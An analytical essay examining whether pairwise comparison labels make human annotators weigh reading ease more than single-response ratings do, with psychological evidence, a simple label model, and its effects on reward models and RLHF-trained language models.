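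*Interattribute evaluation theory* (2019) proposes that people judging a value first look for a reference value of the same kind, such as an average or another option's value. If they don't find one, they may use another feature of the option they are judging. A labeler who sees only one response and can't tell how accurate it is might therefore judge its accuracy by how clearly it is written. She might rely less on clarity when she can check the response against a second one.

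People may also combine information differently when they compare. Weaver and Garcia, in *The adding-and-averaging effect in bundles of information*, found that people average the information about an option when they judge it alone but add it up when they compare options. Suppose a response contains an explanation worth 9 points and a mildly useful extra paragraph worth 5. Averaging gives 7, less than the explanation would get alone, but adding gives 14. If labelers behave like Weaver and Garcia's participants, they would tend to penalize the extra paragraph when they rate single responses and reward it when they compare, even though it takes effort to read.

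Seeing a second response helps a labeler notice omissions more than errors. If one response dates an event to 1912 and the other to 1914, she learns that at least one is wrong, but not which. Students who compared CD changers knew that less distortion was better, but she has no such rule for choosing between two dates. So comparison could favor the higher-quality response when it exposes an omission, but when the responses contradict each other, she may well choose the one that reads better unless she looks up the answer.

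Which argument applies depends largely on whether labelers find ease or accuracy harder to judge when they see only one text, and researchers could ask them. Hsee asked students a similar question in an experiment on hiring a programmer. After judging a single candidate, the students rated how clear an idea they had of how good the candidate's grades and programming experience were, from 1 (no idea) to 4 (a clear idea). These ratings averaged 3.7 for grades and 2.1 for experience with an unfamiliar programming language.

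Students' salary offers changed in the direction these answers suggest. Those who saw only one candidate offered $32,700 if that candidate had better grades and $26,800 if that candidate had more experience. Those who saw both offered slightly more to the experienced candidate, $33,200 compared with $31,200. A labeler could answer the same two questions about ease and accuracy in less than a minute, but her answers might be less reliable because people can respond to ease without noticing it.

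### When people have to choose

When a labeler switches from rating single responses to pairwise labeling, she sees two responses at once instead of one, and she chooses between them instead of rating each. Hsee and colleagues point out that these two changes often occur together in everyday decisions, because choosing between options always involves joint evaluation.

Nowlis and Simonson (1997) separated the effect of choosing from the effect of seeing options together by showing every participant several products at once. Participants who had to choose one tended to prefer cheaper, lower-quality products, such as a $139 Goldstar microwave. Those who rated how likely they were to buy each product preferred more expensive ones, such as a $179 Panasonic. Choosing can therefore change preferences even when people see the same options. If processing ease counts for more in pairwise labels than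 in single-response ratings, the reason could be the act of choosing rather than the presence of a second response.

Ease can affect choices, as it did when Mandler and colleagues' participants chose between gray shapes. In an experiment by Kunst-Wilson and Zajonc (1980), participants saw irregular octagons for about a millisecond each, too briefly to make them out. They then saw pairs of octagons, one old and one new. They preferred the old one about 60% of the time, but did no better than chance at identifying which one they had seen before.

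*Attributions of Fluency*, by Mantonakis, Bernstein and Loftus, describes how Whittlesea and Price (2001) tried to explain why the same ease affected liking but not recognition. Their participants saw pictures one, three or five times. Participants no longer preferred the repeated pictures when they had to justify their preferences, and their recognition improved with repetition when they relied on a general sense of familiarity. The effect of ease therefore seems to depend on whether people go by an overall impression or analyze what they see. Asking labelers to write down reasons for their choices might make ease less influential, but results from briefly flashed pictures may not hold for paragraphs of text.

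The octagon experiment doesn't show that choosing made ease more influential, because no group rated the octagons separately. Suppose that each shape gives a person an impression that varies randomly by the same amount, and she picks the one with the better impression. If the average impressions differ by d standard deviations, she picks the better one with probability

P = Φ(d/√2),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A choice rate of 60% corresponds to a difference of about 0.36 standard deviations. People who rated the octagons one at a time might have shown a difference of that size too, in which case comparison would have added nothing.

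Ease can also affect whether people choose at all. Novemsky, Dhar, Schwarz and Simonson (2007) found that people were more likely to postpone a choice when they read the product descriptions in a difficult font. The font was the same for all the products, so it favored none of them. It made the decision feel harder, and people apparently took this as a sign that they didn't have a clear preference. The effect disappeared when the researchers led participants to attribute the difficulty to something irrelevant. Labelers usually can't postpone a choice, but some can mark two responses as about equally good, and they might do this more often when both texts are difficult.

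In other experiments, Novemsky and colleagues made the choice feel harder by asking for many reasons instead of a few. This evidence is less reliable. Replication Index's *Why Are Ease of Retrieval Effects so Hard to Replicate?* (2021) argues that publication bias can fully explain 200 significant results from research on how easily things come to mind, and that the only registered replication is consistent with this. The criticism also casts doubt on Hansen and Wänke's results with two or eight arguments, but it doesn't apply to experiments with fonts.

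### Why a pair is not a short list

Hsee and colleagues treat joint and separate evaluation as the ends of a continuum. They class viewing options one after another as separate evaluation with an element of comparison, because people may remember the earlier options.

People who remember an earlier option don't always compare the next one with it. In the dispute between neighbors, the same people rated both settlements, yet most rated the equal split higher. Students who had chosen between the two chocolates had also seen both sizes. Those who ate the larger one enjoyed it 0.64 points more on a nine-point scale, but the difference was not statistically significant. Mantonakis and colleagues compare absolute judgments to perfect pitch, the rare ability to name a note played alone. Many more people can name a note after hearing another one, but they have to remember the first note.

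In the drawing experiment, however, seeing the drawings in sequence was enough to make people prefer the clear ones. They saw dozens of each kind, so they had many chances to learn how clear a drawing could be. A labeler judging a single pair can compare each response with only one other, but the other response stays in view while she decides.

A more serious problem with applying the mixed-list results to labelers is that people reading a mixed list can compare how easy the statements are to read, but not their content. A statement about where Keanu Reeves was born may follow one about a city in Chile. The reader can notice that one was easier to read, but the statement about Chile doesn't help her judge whether the one about Reeves is true. A labeler who sees two responses to the same prompt can compare both ease and content. A mixed list could therefore increase the influence of ease on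 judgments of truth even if seeing a pair of responses increased the influence of accuracy more than that of ease.

Ease could also have more influence in a pair because a labeler has to choose one option, whereas someone rating a list can give two statements the same score. A small difference in ease that would disappear when a rater rounds to the nearest point on a scale can still determine which option a labeler chooses.

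Long responses are also harder to compare than dictionaries or CD changers. Hsee's students could take in two short descriptions at a glance and check them feature by feature. A labeler has to read one response and then the other, so by the time she finishes, she may remember the first mainly as clear or confusing. She can go back and compare them claim by claim, but this takes effort. If she doesn't, her task is closer to judging two items in a list, and she loses much of the help that a second response could have given her in judging accuracy.

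## What would it mean for pairwise labels to magnify ease?

Pairwise labels magnify ease if labelers give ease more weight relative to quality when they compare responses than when they rate each one alone. Even if that weight stays the same, labelers could pick the easier response more often because they judge more consistently with both texts in front of them, or because they have no way to record a tie. A simple model of a label helps to tell magnification apart from these other changes.

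### Ease, quality and noise

Suppose a labeler compares responses A and B. Let Δq be A's quality minus B's, and let Δf be A's ease minus B's. The model gives the probability that she prefers A as

P(A preferred) = σ((Δq + wΔf)/s),

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x), the same curve as in the Bradley–Terry formula. The weight w is an exchange rate between ease and quality. If w is 0.1, one unit of ease makes up for a tenth of a unit of quality. The noise s stands for whatever makes her judgment inconsistent, such as fatigue or a sentence she missed. The larger it is, the closer her choice comes to a coin toss.

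What counts as quality depends on the developer. A developer who wants clear explanations should count clarity as part of q, so that f covers only the ease they do not want to reward.

Now suppose A is better by 0.2 and B is easier by 0.5, in invented units.

| Situation | w | s | (Δq + wΔf)/s | Labelers who prefer A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.1 | 1 | 0.15 | 53.7% |
| Half the noise | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.30 | 57.4% |
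| More weight on ease | 0.6 | 1 | −0.10 | 47.5% |
| Both changes | 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.20 | 45.0% |

Halving the noise raises A's share of the labels, because A has the higher total of ease and quality and labelers now notice this more reliably. Unlike a reduction in noise, a larger w can turn B's minority into a majority. In this example, that happens once w passes 0.4, where B's advantage in ease is worth as much as A's advantage in quality.

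Comparison could plausibly reduce noise, because a rater's strictness and any drift in her standards over an afternoon mostly cancel out when she judges both responses at once.

Less noise can look like magnification if the responses are equally good. Suppose Δq is zero, B is still easier by 0.5, and w is 0.1. Labelers choose B 51.2% of the time when s is 1 and 52.5% when s is 0.5. In an experiment that used only equally good responses, ease would seem to have more influence at the lower s, although labelers would still trade it against quality at the same rate.

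To estimate w, researchers therefore need pairs that differ in quality as well as ease. A logistic regression on the labels gives a coefficient of 1/s for quality and w/s for ease, and dividing the second by the first cancels the noise and leaves w. The ratio doesn't show whether ease gained influence or quality lost it, which is the problem Li and Hsee raised about the two dictionaries. A developer may not care, since the labels would be the same either way.

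### When labelers can't call a tie

A forced choice also records small differences that rounding would hide in ratings. Suppose a labeler in the label model may call two responses equal whenever they seem to her to differ by less than 0.5 units. At the starting point in the table, she would prefer A 41% of the time, prefer B 34% of the time and call a tie the remaining 24%. Without the tie option, she would choose A 53.7% of the time and B 46.3%. She gives ease the same weight in both cases, but under forced choice about a quarter of her labels record preferences she would otherwise have marked as ties, and ease influences these too.

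When she can't see any difference in quality, she might also choose the response that was more pleasant to read. Her w would then be larger for close pairs than for others, so no single value would describe her. This would count as magnification if she gave ease less weight when rating the same close responses alone, on a scale fine enough to record small differences.

For *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) collected both ratings and choices for the same responses. Annotators saw a prompt and two responses, rated each on five-point scales for helpfulness and other qualities, and then said which was better and by how much. They could reject both responses as invalid but couldn't call them equally good, because the researchers wanted to discourage noncommittal answers and make annotators look closely at minor differences. In 45.5% of the pairs where both responses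 had the same helpfulness score, annotators still consistently preferred one.

Pairwise choices can evidently reveal differences that a five-point scale misses. These differences could be in ease, quality or both, since nobody measured how easy the responses were to read.

The same data weakly suggest that choosing between responses is less noisy than rating them. After broadly similar filtering, agreement among annotators was 0.843 for choices and 0.791 for helpfulness ratings, where 1 is perfect agreement. But the annotators also had both responses available when they gave the ratings, so the comparison provides little evidence about the effect of seeing two responses instead of one.

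### How a reward model absorbs the weight

A Bradley–Terry reward model assigns scores whose differences reproduce the labelers' choices. If the labels follow the model above, and the reward model has enough of them and can tell easy text from hard text, its score for response y to prompt x approaches

r(x, y) = (q + wf)/s + c(x).

The term c(x) can be any number that depends only on the prompt. It cancels when we compare two responses to the same prompt. Scores from such a model are therefore comparable only within a prompt, as Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) point out in *HelpSteer2*.

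The labelers' w is now part of the score. More labels won't remove it, because averaging cancels random mistakes but not a preference that labelers share. In the worked example, A's score is 0.15 above B's with the starting values and 0.30 above it with half the noise. With w at 0.6, A's score is 0.10 below B's, so the reward model ranks B higher even though it is the worse response.

A reward model trained on single-response ratings also learns to reward ease, by as much as raters weight it when they see one response. Switching from choices to ratings would therefore reduce the problem only if comparing responses raises that weight, w.

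Ordinary tests of reward models might not reveal the difference. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang and colleagues trained reward models on ratings and on choices for the same responses, then used the RewardBench benchmark to measure how often each model scored the better of two responses higher. The best model trained only on ratings scored 93.0, and the best trained only on choices scored 92.7. If a benchmark contains few pairs in which the better response is harder to read, two reward models can disagree about those pairs and still have nearly equal overall accuracy.

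RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* describes how a reward model compresses many features of a response, such as helpfulness and honesty, into one score. A developer therefore can't tell from a high score how much of it came from ease. The reward model may also respond to features that tend to accompany ease, such as short sentences or headings, without representing ease itself, and it may continue to reward them where they no longer help anyone.

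### From the score to the language model

Developers usually train the language model to earn high scores while penalizing it for moving too far from a reference model, which is normally the version they started with. For one prompt, they look for the response probabilities π(y) that maximize

Σ π(y) [r(y) − β log(π(y)/π_ref(y))].

The second term adds up to β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another. A larger β keeps the language model closer to the reference.

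At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one response to another can't improve the total. This is true only if r(y) − β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) is the same for every response. Solving for π(y) gives

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β),

where the symbol ∝ means that the probabilities still have to be scaled to add up to 1.

This step can turn a small difference between labels into a large difference between responses. Suppose the reference model is equally likely to write A or B, and β is 0.1. At the starting point in the worked example, the trained model would write A 82% of the time when it wrote either A or B. Halving the noise would raise that share to 95%, while raising w to 0.6 instead would lower it to 27%. The increase in w would thus reduce the share of labelers who preferred A by about 6 points, but reduce A's share of the model's output by 55 points.

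A developer can also correct for a change in noise more easily than for a change in weight. Dividing r by β gives (q + wf)/(sβ), so halving the noise s has the same effect as halving β. The developer can undo this by doubling β, but no choice of β changes the weight w.

### When the reward favors probable text

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, applied this kind of reasoning to typicality bias, a preference for text that a base language model finds more probable, with quality held equal. A base model is one that has only learned to predict text. They cite research on processing fluency and mere exposure as reasons to expect such a preference, and write the reward as

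r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π_ref(y | x) + ε(x).

Here r_true is how well the response does its task, α is the strength of the bias, and ε(x) is a noise term that depends only on the prompt. When this reward goes into the solution above, the middle term becomes exp((α/β) log π_ref), which is just π_ref raised to the power α/β. The noise term cancels, leaving

π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^(1 + α/β) · exp(r_true(x, y)/β).

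Suppose three jokes are equally good, and the reference model tells them 50%, 30% and 20% of the time. With β at 0.1, the trained model would tell them this often:

| α | Exponent | First joke | Second joke | Third joke |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50.0% | 30.0% | 20.0% |
| 0.1 | 2 | 65.8% | 23.7% | 10.5% |
| 0.5 | 6 | 95.2% | 4.4% | 0.4% |

Training would preserve the proportions among equally good jokes if not for the bias, which makes the most common joke displace the others. Zhang and colleagues argue that this is a major cause of mode collapse, in which a trained model mostly repeats a few stock responses although its base model could produce many.

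If text probability measured ease perfectly, so that f = log π_ref, then α would equal w/s. It would rise if labelers gave ease more weight or if they became less noisy, so a larger α in pairwise labels than in ratings would not show that pairwise comparison magnifies ease. Researchers would have to compare α with the coefficient for quality, as they would with any other measure of ease.

The variety of a model's output doesn't reveal α either, because other stages of training also affect that variety. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, studied supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers instead of preferences. With few examples, models could end up less or more varied than the people or programs they were imitating, and more examples brought them closer to the same level of variety. They also cite work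 in which some families of models lost most of their variety during supervised fine-tuning and others lost it during preference training.

### Did the labelers compare anything?

Zhang and colleagues estimated α from the HelpSteer dataset. They selected 6,874 pairs in which both responses answered the same prompt and had the same correctness rating. They then tested whether the more probable response tended to have the higher helpfulness rating. They took the probabilities from two large base models, Llama 3.1 405B and GLM 4.5.

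| Base model | Pairs | α | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Equal correctness | 0.57 | 0.07 |
| GLM 4.5 | Equal correctness | 0.65 | 0.07 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | All 28,283, adjusted for correctness | 0.46 | 0.05 |
| GLM 4.5 | All 28,283, adjusted for correctness | 0.49 | 0.05 |

Among pairs with equal correctness, a response with a one-standard-deviation advantage in probability had 1.42 to 1.47 times the odds of receiving the higher helpfulness rating. It would receive the higher rating about 59% of the time. The analysis has no outcome for a tie, so it presumably excluded pairs with equal helpfulness ratings. If so, the advantage across all pairs with equal correctness would be smaller.

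Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023), who describe the dataset in *HelpSteer*, had a pool of about 200 people rate each response from 0 to 4, independently of the other responses. They chose this over the usual practice of comparing responses, partly because the number of possible comparisons grows quickly with the number of responses. Zhang and colleagues formed the pairs afterward.

If α measures a preference for ease, it measures the preference labelers show when they rate one response at a time. This is evidence that ease matters even when two responses aren't side by side, but not that comparison strengthens the preference. To show that comparison does so, the preference would have to be stronger in pairwise labels than in single-response ratings.

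Zhang and colleagues also analyzed 2,500 pairs from each of four other preference datasets, using five smaller base models. These datasets mostly lack separate ratings of correctness, so the researchers counted how often the preferred response was the more probable one. They report that this rate exceeded 50% by 4 to 12 points, although the rates in their chart run from 51.6% to 61.7%. With 2,500 pairs, the margin of error is about 2 points, so the lowest rate is compatible with no preference for the more probable response.

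These four datasets can't show the effect of comparison either, because they differ in their prompts, responses and judges as well as in how the judges gave their verdicts. One consists of human judgments of summaries, one of human ratings, one of GPT-4 labels and one of a mixture. There was also no control for correctness, so the preferred response may have been more probable because it was more accurate.

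### What equal correctness leaves out

Two responses that match on correctness can still differ in quality. HelpSteer's labelers also rated coherence, which the guidelines define as consistency and clarity of expression. These ratings correlated with helpfulness at 0.63. The more probable response may also be more coherent, and labelers who favored it for that reason were doing what the developers wanted.

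In the same paper, Wang and colleagues used text probability as a measure of quality. They calculated the probability of their trained model's answers under a base model and treated higher probability as a sign of greater coherence. Zhang and colleagues treat almost the same quantity as a measure of bias. Adding the coherence ratings to their regression would be an easy way to find out how much of α remains.

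The correctness ratings are also coarse, so two responses that both received a 3 may differ in accuracy by nearly a full point. If the more accurate one is usually more probable, α will absorb some of this difference.

The error could also be in the other direction, making α too low. If easy text seems truer, labelers may have rated the more readable response as more correct than it was. Matching on that rating would pair it with a response that was harder to read but more accurate. The correctness ratings would then include part of the influence of ease. A check against independently verified facts would avoid this, but the published estimates don't include one.

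### Putting the estimate into the formula

The estimate of 0.57 can't be put directly into the exponent 1 + α/β, because the two α's are in different units. The formula uses the log probability of the whole response, whereas Zhang and colleagues estimated α from the average log probability per token, a token being a word or part of a word. Ignoring this difference would give an exponent of 6.7 with β at 0.1, even more extreme than the last row of the table of jokes.

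For responses of T tokens, an effect of 0.57 per unit of the average is an effect of 0.57/T per unit of the total. HelpSteer's responses average 497 characters, or roughly 125 tokens, so the effect per unit of the total is about 0.005. The exponent is then about 1.05, instead of the 6.7 that results from substituting 0.57 directly. With β at 0.01, it would be about 1.5. The estimate still implies sharpening, but much milder sharpening than the direct substitution suggests, and longer responses would make it milder still.

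The choice of units also affects response length. Every additional token lowers the total probability of a response or leaves it unchanged, so a reward for total probability favors short responses, while a reward for the per-token average has no such built-in preference. Anyone using the formula to predict how labels change a language model would first have to find out which version describes labelers better.

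### Is probable text easy to read?

Psychologists who study reading measure how unexpected a word is by its surprisal, the negative logarithm of its probability in context. According to the research review in *Language models emulate certain cognitive profiles* (2024), many studies have found that reading time rises roughly in proportion to surprisal, in English and other languages. Text probability is therefore a reasonable rough measure of reading ease.

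However, the largest language models aren't the best source of these probabilities. In *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit*, Oh and Schuler (2022) found that larger models predicted human reading times less well than smaller ones, even though they were better at predicting text. The larger models underestimated how hard names are for people to read and overestimated the difficulty of function words such as conjunctions. Oh and Schuler suspect that large models memorize sequences that people have to read word by word.

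The amount of training matters too. In *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best* (2023), Oh found that most models matched reading times best after about two billion tokens of training text, and matched them less well with further training. *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* (2026) describes evidence that the surprisal of modern models fails to capture some effects of word probability on reading, and that this gets worse as models grow. A base model with 405 billion parameters is therefore a questionable stand-in for a human reader.

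Zhang and colleagues found that larger base models tended to match labelers' preferences more often than smaller ones. If labelers were mainly rewarding ease of reading, one might expect the opposite, since the probabilities of smaller models tend to follow reading times more closely. Larger models also encode more facts, so their probabilities may better indicate whether a response is right. This evidence is only suggestive, because the studies of reading time used different models and ordinary reading material instead of chatbot responses.

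One text can be more probable than another without being easier to read. A good base model will assign a far higher probability to "Water boils at 100 °C at sea level" than to "Water boils at 90 °C at sea level", though the first is no easier to read. Changing the font can make a text harder to read without changing its probability.

Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, scored stories by their average surprisal per token and found that very short ones seemed unpredictable just because they were short. The first few tokens of a text are hard to guess, and a short text has few others to bring down the average. One story consisting only of the word "Silence" scored extremely high. They solved this by giving the scoring model the writing prompt before the story.

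They also cite research showing that the quality of generated text declines at both ends of the probability range. Very improbable text is often incoherent, and human writing isn't usually the most probable text. A reward that rises steadily with log π_ref can't be right over that whole range, because it would keep scoring more predictable text higher even when readers found it boring.

### An experiment to isolate the weight

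To estimate w directly, researchers would have to vary ease and quality independently and collect both kinds of label for the same responses. For each of a few hundred questions with checkable answers, they could write a complete answer and one with a known flaw, such as a wrong date or two missing side effects. They would then paraphrase each answer twice, once to make it easier to read and once to make it harder.

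Every answer would need more than one easy and one hard paraphrase, so that no pair shares whole sentences. Otherwise a labeler could find the flaw by spotting the words that differ, which is much simpler than comparing two normal responses. A separate group would check that the paraphrases preserve the content, and could also provide reading times and ratings of felt ease. These would fix the units of f without drawing the main labelers' attention to ease.

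The main labelers would be randomly assigned to one of four tasks:

| Responses on screen | Task |
|---|---|
| One | Rate it from 0 to 100 |
| Two | Rate each from 0 to 100 |
| Two | Choose the better one or call a tie |
| Two | Choose the better one, with no ties |

Giving each of the four tasks to a different group would separate the effects of changes that usually happen together. If w is higher when people rate two responses than when they rate one, seeing a second response is enough to magnify ease. If w rises only when people choose between responses, choosing magnifies ease, as it may have when Nowlis and Simonson's participants picked the cheaper microwave. If w rises only when ties aren't allowed, labelers are probably using ease to settle close calls.

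Ratings and choices come in different units, but w can be estimated from either. In a regression of ratings on quality and ease, w is the slope for ease divided by the slope for quality. If people spread their ratings more widely when they see two responses, both slopes increase by the same factor and w stays the same, so the wider spread alone would not look like magnification.

Quality has to be measured from the known flaws and not from the labelers' own ratings, because ratings contain random error. Without that error, researchers with existing data could test whether ease predicts choices beyond the ratings. The ratings already include the ordinary weight of ease, so any remaining effect would be additional. Suppose, however, that w is 0.1 in both protocols, s is 1, and a fifth of the variation in ratings at any given level of ease is error. The regression would then give ratings a coefficient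 of about 0.8 and ease one of about 0.02. The ratio of ease to ratings is 0.025, which is a quarter of w, so ease would appear to have gained a quarter more weight although w is the same in both protocols.

HelpSteer2-Preference comes closest to this design because it has ratings and choices for the same responses, but it can't isolate w. Nobody varied how easy the responses were to read. The ratings also involved comparison, because annotators rated the two responses to a prompt one after the other. Wang and colleagues write in the HelpSteer2 paper that they wanted the scores to reflect how much better one response was than the other. The developers also discarded the 22% of pairs in which annotators' preferences averaged about zero when they prepared the choices for training, and a small difference in ease could matter most in those pairs.

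The experiment could require thousands of labels. Suppose the responses in each pair differ in ease by 0.5 units, in either direction, and s is known to be 1. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in w from 0.1 to 0.6, researchers would need roughly 1,000 labels for each of the two tasks they compare. To detect a rise from 0.1 to 0.2, they would need about 25,000 per task. These figures assume that ratings are as informative as choices. They also assume that labels from one person are independent, which they aren't. Researchers would also have to estimate s from the same data, so they should include some flaws serious enough for most labelers to notice.

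## Do people weigh ease more when comparing two responses?

Nobody seems to have run the experiment described above, or any other human study that varies how easy responses are to read and compares ratings with choices. In the closest studies, people both rated and compared the same responses. These studies can show whether ratings and choices give different results, but not whether ease is the reason.

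*Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023), an early comparison of this kind, used 500 pairs of short responses (about 49 words each on average) from the small language model Alpaca-7B. Thirteen Amazon Mechanical Turk workers rated the 1,000 responses one at a time from 1 to 7, and thirteen others compared the pairs. Four people judged each item. The second group could call two responses equally good or bad but were asked to do so sparingly.

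Bansal and colleagues combined three people's judgments of each item and treated the higher-rated response as the preferred one. The table gives the percentage of all pairs that had each combination of results.

| Result from ratings | Choice: equal | Choice: response 1 | Choice: response 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 13.3 | 12.4 | 15.1 |
| Response 1 better | 8.2 | 13.1 | 7.8 |
| Response 2 better | 9.3 | 6.4 | 14.2 |

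The two methods agreed on 40.6% of pairs and disagreed on 59.4%. (The paper's introduction gives 58% for people, but its tables attribute that figure to GPT-3.5.) In most of the disagreements, which made up 45% of all pairs, one method produced a winner and the other a tie. The two methods picked opposite winners in only 14.2% of pairs.

Some of the ties probably come from rounding. In the paper's examples, averages of three ratings appear as whole numbers, so averages of 4.67 and 5.33 would both become 5 and count as a tie. Averages of 4.33 and 4.67 are closer together but would become 4 and 5 and produce a winner.

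### How much disagreement would noise produce?

The two methods agreed on 40.6% of pairs, not much better than the 33% or so expected if people had answered at random but given each answer as often as they actually did. But people who compared the same pair didn't agree much with each other either. Bansal and colleagues found that one person's choice matched the majority of three others 62.7% of the time.

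That figure includes half credit for cases where only one of the two judgments is a tie, so it isn't directly comparable to 40.6%. Scoring the ratings against the choices in the same way gives 40.6 + 45.0/2, or about 63.1%. The ratings therefore matched people's choices about as well as people's choices matched each other.

This comparison somewhat understates the effect of the method, because the majority of three people is more reliable than one person. If one person matches the majority of three others 62.7% of the time, two such majorities should match about 68% of the time. This estimate ignores ties and assumes that every pair is equally hard to judge. It would leave a gap of about five points to attribute to the method, and with only 500 pairs, part of that could be chance.

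Even those five points may not reflect a change in what people value, because the ratings may have been noisier than the choices. A fourth person's rating of a response differed from the average of the other three by 1.08 points on average. When the ratings favored one response, its average lead was only 1.58 points if the choices agreed with the ratings and about 1.3 points if they didn't. Having stricter raters for one response than for the other could easily reverse a gap of that size.

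Bansal and colleagues interpret the smaller gaps differently. They suggest that when two responses are close in quality, people favor particular qualities, such as accuracy over coherence, which makes the results inconsistent. That may be true, but noise would also cause the most disagreement in close pairs.

Close pairs can give inconsistent results even when people only make comparisons. In *Compare without Despair* (Ghosh, Srinivasan and Swayamdipta, 2024), raters compared summaries by the same two language models, with five different pairs for each of 100 news articles. They picked the same model only 46% of the time. The summaries changed from pair to pair, so some of these switches may have been justified. But results were less consistent when the two models' outputs were harder to tell apart.

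Bansal and colleagues also tried a third method, in which annotators saw both responses and scored each one. These scores led to a different result from the separate ratings in 58% of 500 comparisons, and they conclude that annotators attend to different qualities when they see a pair. But they didn't have a second group of people rate the same responses alone, so we can't tell how much of that 58%, or of the original 59.4%, is disagreement that would occur even if the method stayed the same. Their description of this test also doesn't specify whether people or GPT-3.5 gave the scores.

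Another of their results is harder to explain by noisy labels alone. They trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings of responses and another on its choices between responses. Alpaca-7B then wrote 64 responses to each new instruction, and each reward model selected the one it scored highest. When people compared responses with those of DaVinci-003, an older OpenAI model, Alpaca's ordinary responses won 33.9% of the time, those selected by the ratings model won 39.2%, and those selected by the choices model won 45.1%. But when people rated the responses instead, the ratings model did slightly better, with a gain of about 5 points compared with about 4 for the choices model.

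This suggests that ratings and choices favor somewhat different things, and that a reward model can learn the difference. It's weak evidence about human labels, because GPT-3.5 provided the training labels. The reversal also depends on a difference of a point or less in the human ratings, across 553 instructions.

None of this shows which responses benefit from comparison. If comparison magnified ease, choices that reversed the ratings should favor the easier response more often than the harder one. Researchers could check this with little work by measuring how readable the responses in the 500 pairs are. The data contain only about 71 such reversals, so the easier response would have to win at least 62% of them to rule out an even split. Researchers would also have to check which response was more accurate, since people might have chosen the easier one for its accuracy.

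### What the annotators wrote

Bansal and colleagues write in their abstract that people rate denser responses higher but prefer accuracy when they compare two responses. This runs against the simple idea that comparison magnifies differences in ease, because comparison would be giving accuracy more weight. The finding is a little ambiguous, though. Dense text is often harder to read, so easier responses could also benefit if people stopped rewarding density when they compare.

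The paper's example of density shows the opposite pattern. The task was to write a question that contained a blank, used the word "peeling", and had PersonX as its answer. One response was a short question and the other was a longer story that ended by giving the answer. Neither contained a blank. Two of the three people who compared them preferred the story, one because the question was easy to answer and the other because the short version was "kind of boring in comparison". People who rated each response on its own gave the story a 2 and the short question a 4, mainly because the story broke more rules.

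Raters may have favored the more entertaining response when comparing the two because both had failed at the task. They can check a single response against the instructions, but when they have to choose between two failures, they need another reason to prefer one.

In another example, the task was to explain what the video game series Age of Empires is, given a passage about it. One response summarized the passage, while the other copied it almost word for word until the response was cut off. All three people who compared them chose the copy because it contained more information. The separate ratings favored the summary, 5 to 4, and two of the three people who rated the copy objected that it merely repeated the passage. Comparison doesn't seem to have magnified the effect of ease here, since the copy was the denser text. The result fits the idea that comparison helps people notice missing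 information, though comparison also seems to have distracted them from what was wrong with the longer response.

A third example comes closest to what we would expect if comparison magnified differences in fluency. Two responses described a restaurant that served English food at high prices. One described it inaccurately, as "English-speaking" and with a range of prices. Of the three people who compared the responses, one chose the inaccurate one because it "flows better". The other two chose the accurate one, which also scored higher when the responses were rated separately. The smoother wording therefore influenced one person but did not change the overall result.

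Bansal and colleagues collected explanations for 50 pairs and printed six of them, but they didn't count how often people gave each reason. They also misread at least one explanation. They report that people found the rejected response in one pair "a bit unnatural" compared with the chosen one, but the annotator who used that phrase applied it to both responses and preferred the one the majority rejected.

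Whittlesea and Price's experiment with pictures suggests that the explanations may also not reflect how people judge when they don't have to give reasons. The guidelines told both groups that a coherent response should be easy to understand, so an annotator who rewarded ease was partly following instructions.

Bansal and colleagues measured only two surface features, length and the number of different words, and neither had a noticeable effect. The preferred and rejected responses both averaged 49.5 words, and longer responses didn't receive higher ratings. But a short response can be harder to follow than a long one, so these results don't rule out an effect of ease.

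### More agreement with two items in view

Two later studies had the same people use both methods, which removes differences between groups of annotators. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) asked 15 experts, five for each of three types of painting, to judge 150 Chinese paintings. The experts rated qualities such as composition and brush technique from 1 to 5 and compared pairs of paintings on the same qualities. Agreement among experts, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings, was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings.

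Each expert made 612 comparisons per quality but gave only 50 ratings, which could have made the comparisons look more reliable than they are. Zhao and colleagues report that the advantage remained when they equalized the number of judgments. It tended to be larger for more subjective qualities, such as artistic conception. (They also describe Bansal and colleagues' ratings and choices as coming from the same annotators, although that study used two separate groups.)

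Translations, unlike paintings, can be easy or hard to read. In *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, Song, Riley and colleagues (2025) had professional translators evaluate news translations in three ways: marking errors in one translation at a time, marking errors in two translations side by side, and choosing the better of two without marking errors. The same three translators evaluated each text in all three ways. The table shows how well they agreed on which translation was better, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

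| Languages | One translation, marking errors | Two translations, marking errors | Two translations, choosing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese to English | 0.218 | 0.251 | 0.238 |
| English to German | 0.235 | 0.359 | 0.240 |

This design partly separates seeing two texts from choosing between them. Translators agreed most when they saw both texts and marked errors. When they only chose the better text, they agreed barely more than when they marked errors in one text at a time. Song and colleagues suggest that choosing is harder because translators have to weigh accuracy and style at once. Agreement in both side-by-side tasks was highest for the shortest passages, so the benefits of comparison may be smaller for a chatbot's long answers.

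The translators marked errors much more consistently when they saw two translations side by side. When two Chinese-to-English translations contained the same error, a translator marked it the same way in both translations 24% of the time if she saw them separately and 67% if she saw them together. For English to German, the figures were 40% and 78%. The translators also found more accuracy errors in the side-by-side condition for Chinese to English. This supports the argument that a second text can help people judge quality.

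Higher agreement could come from less noise alone, so we can't infer from it how much weight people give to ease. Song and colleagues' finding about accuracy errors is better evidence of a change in what people notice, but nobody measured whether the translators also noticed more differences in smoothness.

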